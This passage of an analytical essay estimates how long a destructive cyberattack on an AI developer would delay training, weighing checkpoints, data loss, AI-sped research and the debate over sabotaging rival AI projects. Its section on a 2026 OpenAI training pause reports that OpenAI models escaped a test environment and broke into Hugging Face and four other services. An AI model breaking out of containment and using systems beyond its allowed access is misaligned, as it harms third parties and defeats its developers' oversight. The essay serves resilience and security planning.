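Losing a finished model as well adds nothing directly to the formula, since the developer can train the next one without it. But customers would have no model to use until training finished. The example developer would be without a product for 48 days after the attack if it had a week-old checkpoint, or 121 days if it had none. Anthropic would earn about $22 billion in 121 days at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

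An attacker is unlikely to destroy every copy of a model with many customers, because its weights are also on many serving machines, which may belong to several companies. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents computing capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. If several providers hold copies, the attacker would have to reach all of them or take over the system that sends them new models.

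Staff could accidentally destroy the copies of the weights held in accelerators' memory, because these disappear when a machine restarts and shutting machines down is a natural first response to an intrusion. Staff should therefore save the weights from at least one server to an isolated disk before they restart the others.

A copy of the weights from a serving machine may also be less useful than the original. Developers often compress the weights they use to serve customers to save memory. The compressed version can keep the service running, but it is a worse starting point for further training.

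#### Losing AI help with research

A developer that lost its finished models would also lose the ones its own staff use. The resulting delay would depend partly on how much these models speed up research.

METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure how fast the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

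If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would fall to 1.2, or 60 per cent of what it is now. Anthropic would therefore lose about 40 days of research progress for every 100 days without AI.

METR's uncertainty about the pace makes a big difference to this figure. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace had been 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

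| Current pace compared with the old one | Research progress lost per 100 days without AI | Lost in 121 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18 days | 22 days |
| 2 times | 40 days | 48 days |
| 3 times | 53 days | 65 days |

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR (2026) reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can't properly check the central estimate, so the middle row of the table is only a plausible guess.

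The lost research would mostly delay the model after the next one, so these losses can't simply be added to the 101-day setback. Once a training run is under way, its speed depends mainly on the accelerators, and slower researchers would not delay it much.

The developer could reduce the loss by paying for a rival's model or downloading an open one. The open model might be less than a year behind, but even that gap could matter a great deal. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. If AI became the main cause of faster progress only during 2026, a model from a year earlier would restore little of the extra speed. A current model from a rival would help more, if the rival agreed to sell it and the developer agreed to share its code.

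Losing internal models is probably becoming more damaging. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

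Faster research also increases the progress lost to every other kind of delay. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic would lose as much progress in a 101-day setback as it would have lost in a 202-day setback at the earlier pace.

### Losing data, code and experiment records

An attack that destroyed the training data and code would delay the restart. Staff could collect data and rewrite code while engineers rebuilt the cluster, so *R* would equal the duration of the longer job. If replacing the data and code took 60 days, which is a guess, training would restart on day 60 instead of day 21. Without a checkpoint, the setback would be 60 + 80 = 140 days.

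A developer that lost its data and code but kept a week-old checkpoint would still be set back 67 days. That is longer than the 61 days it would need to recover from losing every checkpoint if it could repeat the training at double speed.

Experiment records are harder to value. If final runs account for ten per cent of research compute, the example developer uses 90 million accelerator-days a year on everything else, at a cost of $4.3 billion. A million accelerator-days would therefore be a very low estimate of the compute used to produce its records.

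The developer would not need to repeat most of that work. Its researchers would still remember what they had learned, and some of the compute went on abandoned ideas or on models that never reached customers. But people's memories of exact settings are unreliable, so the developer might have to check the most important ones before risking another $480 million run. Repeating five per cent of the work would take 45 days on 100,000 accelerators.

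| What the attack destroys | Training restarts | Training to repeat | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints | Day 21 | 80 days | 101 days |
| All checkpoints and finished models | Day 21 | 80 days | 101 days, with no service and slower research |
| All checkpoints, data and code | Day 60 | 80 days | 140 days |
| All checkpoints, data, code and experiment records | Day 105 | 80 days | 185 days |

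The last row assumes that researchers need working code and data before they can repeat any experiments. Its result depends heavily on the share of experiments they have to repeat, assumed here to be five per cent. If they had to repeat 20 per cent, the experiments would take 180 days and the total setback would be 320 days.

The setback could be shorter than this estimate. Engineers may have copies of the code on laptops that the attack missed, former collaborators may have copies of datasets, and rivals' publications may answer some of the questions that the lost experiments had settled. No company is known to have lost all of its AI research records, so the estimate has not been tested against a real case.

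### OpenAI's training pause

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks because of the behaviour of its own models, not an attack on its systems. Nothing was destroyed, but the pause is the closest public example of a frontier developer having to stop training and restart it under tighter security.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI also found that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety policy calls critical.

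OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. In the formula, *R* was about 14 days for the paused training, *L* was zero and *W* was greater than zero, which would suggest a setback of less than two weeks.

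The delay was probably longer for some models. When OpenAI published its account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Staff were examining workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, and many of those involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Training could return in the same uneven way after a destructive attack. The example developer might restart its main run on day 21 while thousands of smaller jobs waited for checks. Those jobs would include the experiments needed for the next model, so counting only the days until the main run resumed would understate the disruption.

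Neither OpenAI nor anyone else has published how long its products were delayed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slowdown could postpone Astra's release. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected new models soon but said the pause in training would affect later releases. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, in November. The pause therefore did not delay Astra for long, but outsiders can't know when it would have appeared without the pause.

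New safeguards can also slow training after it resumes. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it monitored. A developer would probably also add safeguards after an attack. If these slowed the example run by ten per cent, they would add three days to the setback if the developer resumed from a week-old checkpoint, or 11 days if it had to start over.

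### Can sabotage stop AI development?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments could hold back a rival's advanced AI projects with attacks like these because such projects are relatively easy to disable. They expected a government to sabotage any rival that tried to be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The attacks they considered ranged from quietly damaging a training run to bombing data centres.

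Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubted that the threat of sabotage would be reliable enough to deter anyone. A nuclear strike is very likely to cause devastation, while an attack on an AI project might fail. They noted that cyberattacks alone may not stop development, since owners can rebuild data centres and developers can move training elsewhere. Developers might also spread training across many sites or put it underground.

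A commenter below their article defended the proposal, arguing that governments can cripple projects that depend on huge concentrations of computing power. The most alarming kind of project, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research by themselves, would probably take months, which the commenter thought would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

Both sides could be right about a single cyberattack. In the example, an attack delays the model by 22 to 185 days, which is a severe loss for a company but doesn't stop it from trying again. To stop a project permanently, an attacker would have to keep succeeding against a victim that now expected attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about sabotage in general, arguing that deterrence might slow the most advanced projects for a while but is unlikely to halt progress permanently, because better algorithms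 and hardware will eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

One commentator on the MAIM proposal argued that cyberattacks can't reliably disable anything for more than days to weeks, and that dozens of large data-centre sites are spread across several companies. The days-to-weeks estimate fits the estimates for rebuilding a cluster, but it leaves out the time needed to repeat lost training. If an attacker erased every checkpoint on day 80 of a training run, the delay would be about 81 days even if the cluster were running again the next morning. Sony Pictures expected some critical systems to be down for about ten weeks after it was attacked, so "days to weeks" is optimistic even for ordinary computers.

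#### The chance of a long delay

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later reviewed the arguments on both sides and estimated probabilities for a scenario with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. Delaney gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gave a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened too, Delaney gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

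Delaney considers attacks ranging from cyberattacks to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere, so this is not an estimate of the danger from wipers specifically. The six-month delay also applies to a whole country's AI development. In the example, a cyberattack on one company would have to destroy its checkpoints, data, code and experiment records to delay it that long, and its competitors would carry on working.

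Delaney also noted that an attacker could plant hidden code in a training run, or merely claim to have done so. Even a false claim could increase the example developer's setback from 28 days to 84 if the developer had planned to restore a week-old checkpoint but could not rule out tampering during the previous 63 days.

If mutual vulnerability keeps the peace, good backups have a drawback. Delaney suggested that people who want MAIM to work might oppose the strictest level of cybersecurity for AI developers, because a government that could disable a project by hacking would have less reason to use missiles. Backups could also make hacking less effective. But a developer without them would also be exposed to criminals and to governments with much less serious motives, and would depend on its attackers to show restraint.

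#### A model of destroyed computing power

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how long physical attacks could delay superintelligence. It projects how quickly the United States and China would reach a target level of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It then repeats the projection without the computing power that an attack would destroy and calculates the difference in time.

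| Attack | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50–90% of existing compute | Little delay, because new chips soon replace what was lost |
| Destroy chip factories and packaging plants | Up to nearly ten times as much delay, but much less if most of the necessary chips are already installed |
| Do both | A similar peak delay, but the attack remains effective until later in AI development |
| Destroy 90% of existing compute, then 90% of each month's new compute | The longest delay |

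No attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. The defending country could recover much of the loss by giving 90 per cent of its surviving compute to its leading developer, which nearly cancelled the effect of attacking data centres and factories together. After some of the smaller attacks, the leading developer ended up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

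The model assumes the defender is determined to continue and can pay for replacements. It also relies on uncertain forecasts of computing power and of how much AI will speed up research. Its results are more useful for comparing kinds of attack than for predicting a date.

The three-year limit doesn't apply to a wiper attack, because the model measures the loss of accelerators, not data. Bombs destroy accelerators, which a country can replace or take from other users, whereas a wiper usually leaves them intact and erases files that took months of computing to produce. Extra accelerators let the developer recreate a checkpoint faster, but they can't recover human feedback or the results of forgotten experiments.

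The model also treats progress in algorithms as permanent, which is reasonable for missile strikes because they don't erase discoveries. An attack on code and experiment records could undo some of that progress, at least within one company, so data loss might set that company back further than the model's results suggest. For a whole country, data loss would probably matter less than the physical attacks, because other developers would have made many of the same discoveries.

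### Which input matters most

In the example, the setback depends most on whether a usable checkpoint survives. A week-old copy reduces the setback from 101 days to 28. The table shows the effect of changing the other inputs one at a time.

| Change | Setback with a week-old copy | Setback with no copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 days | 101 days |
| Training restarts after 11 days | 18 days | 91 days |
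| Training restarts after 26 days | 33 days | 106 days |
| Lost training repeated at double speed | 25 days | 61 days |
| Smaller second cluster used during the outage | 24 days | 97 days |
| Attack on day 20 | 28 days | 41 days |
| Attack on day 95 | 28 days | 116 days |

The timing of an attack during a training run affects the length of the delay only if every saved copy of the model is destroyed. A developer without protected copies has more to lose each day, so an attacker who wants to cause the longest delay would wait until the run was nearly finished. If the developer keeps protected weekly copies, the attacker gains almost nothing by waiting, because the developer would lose at most about a week of training.

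Extra accelerators also save far more time for a developer that has lost everything. Doubling the speed of the repeated training saves 40 days if no copy survives, but only three or four days if a week-old copy survives. Keeping a protected copy is a much cheaper way to save time than a standing arrangement to borrow 100,000 accelerators.

Widespread firmware damage is the main exception. If technicians had to repair every server by hand over 100 days, and each server rejoined the run as soon as it was ready, the cluster would lose about 50 days of training. Restarting from a week-old checkpoint would bring the total setback to about two months.

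Backups deserve priority only until they are reasonably safe. If *p* is the probability that an attack leaves no usable copy, the example developer's expected setback is:

28 + 73*p* days

If *p* is 50 per cent, the expected setback is about 65 days, and perfectly safe backups would save 37 of them. If *p* is five per cent, they would save fewer than four days. Restarting training on day 11 instead of day 21 would save ten days in either case. The two improvements are equally valuable when *p* is about 14 per cent, and below that the developer would gain more from a faster rebuild than from another copy of its checkpoints.
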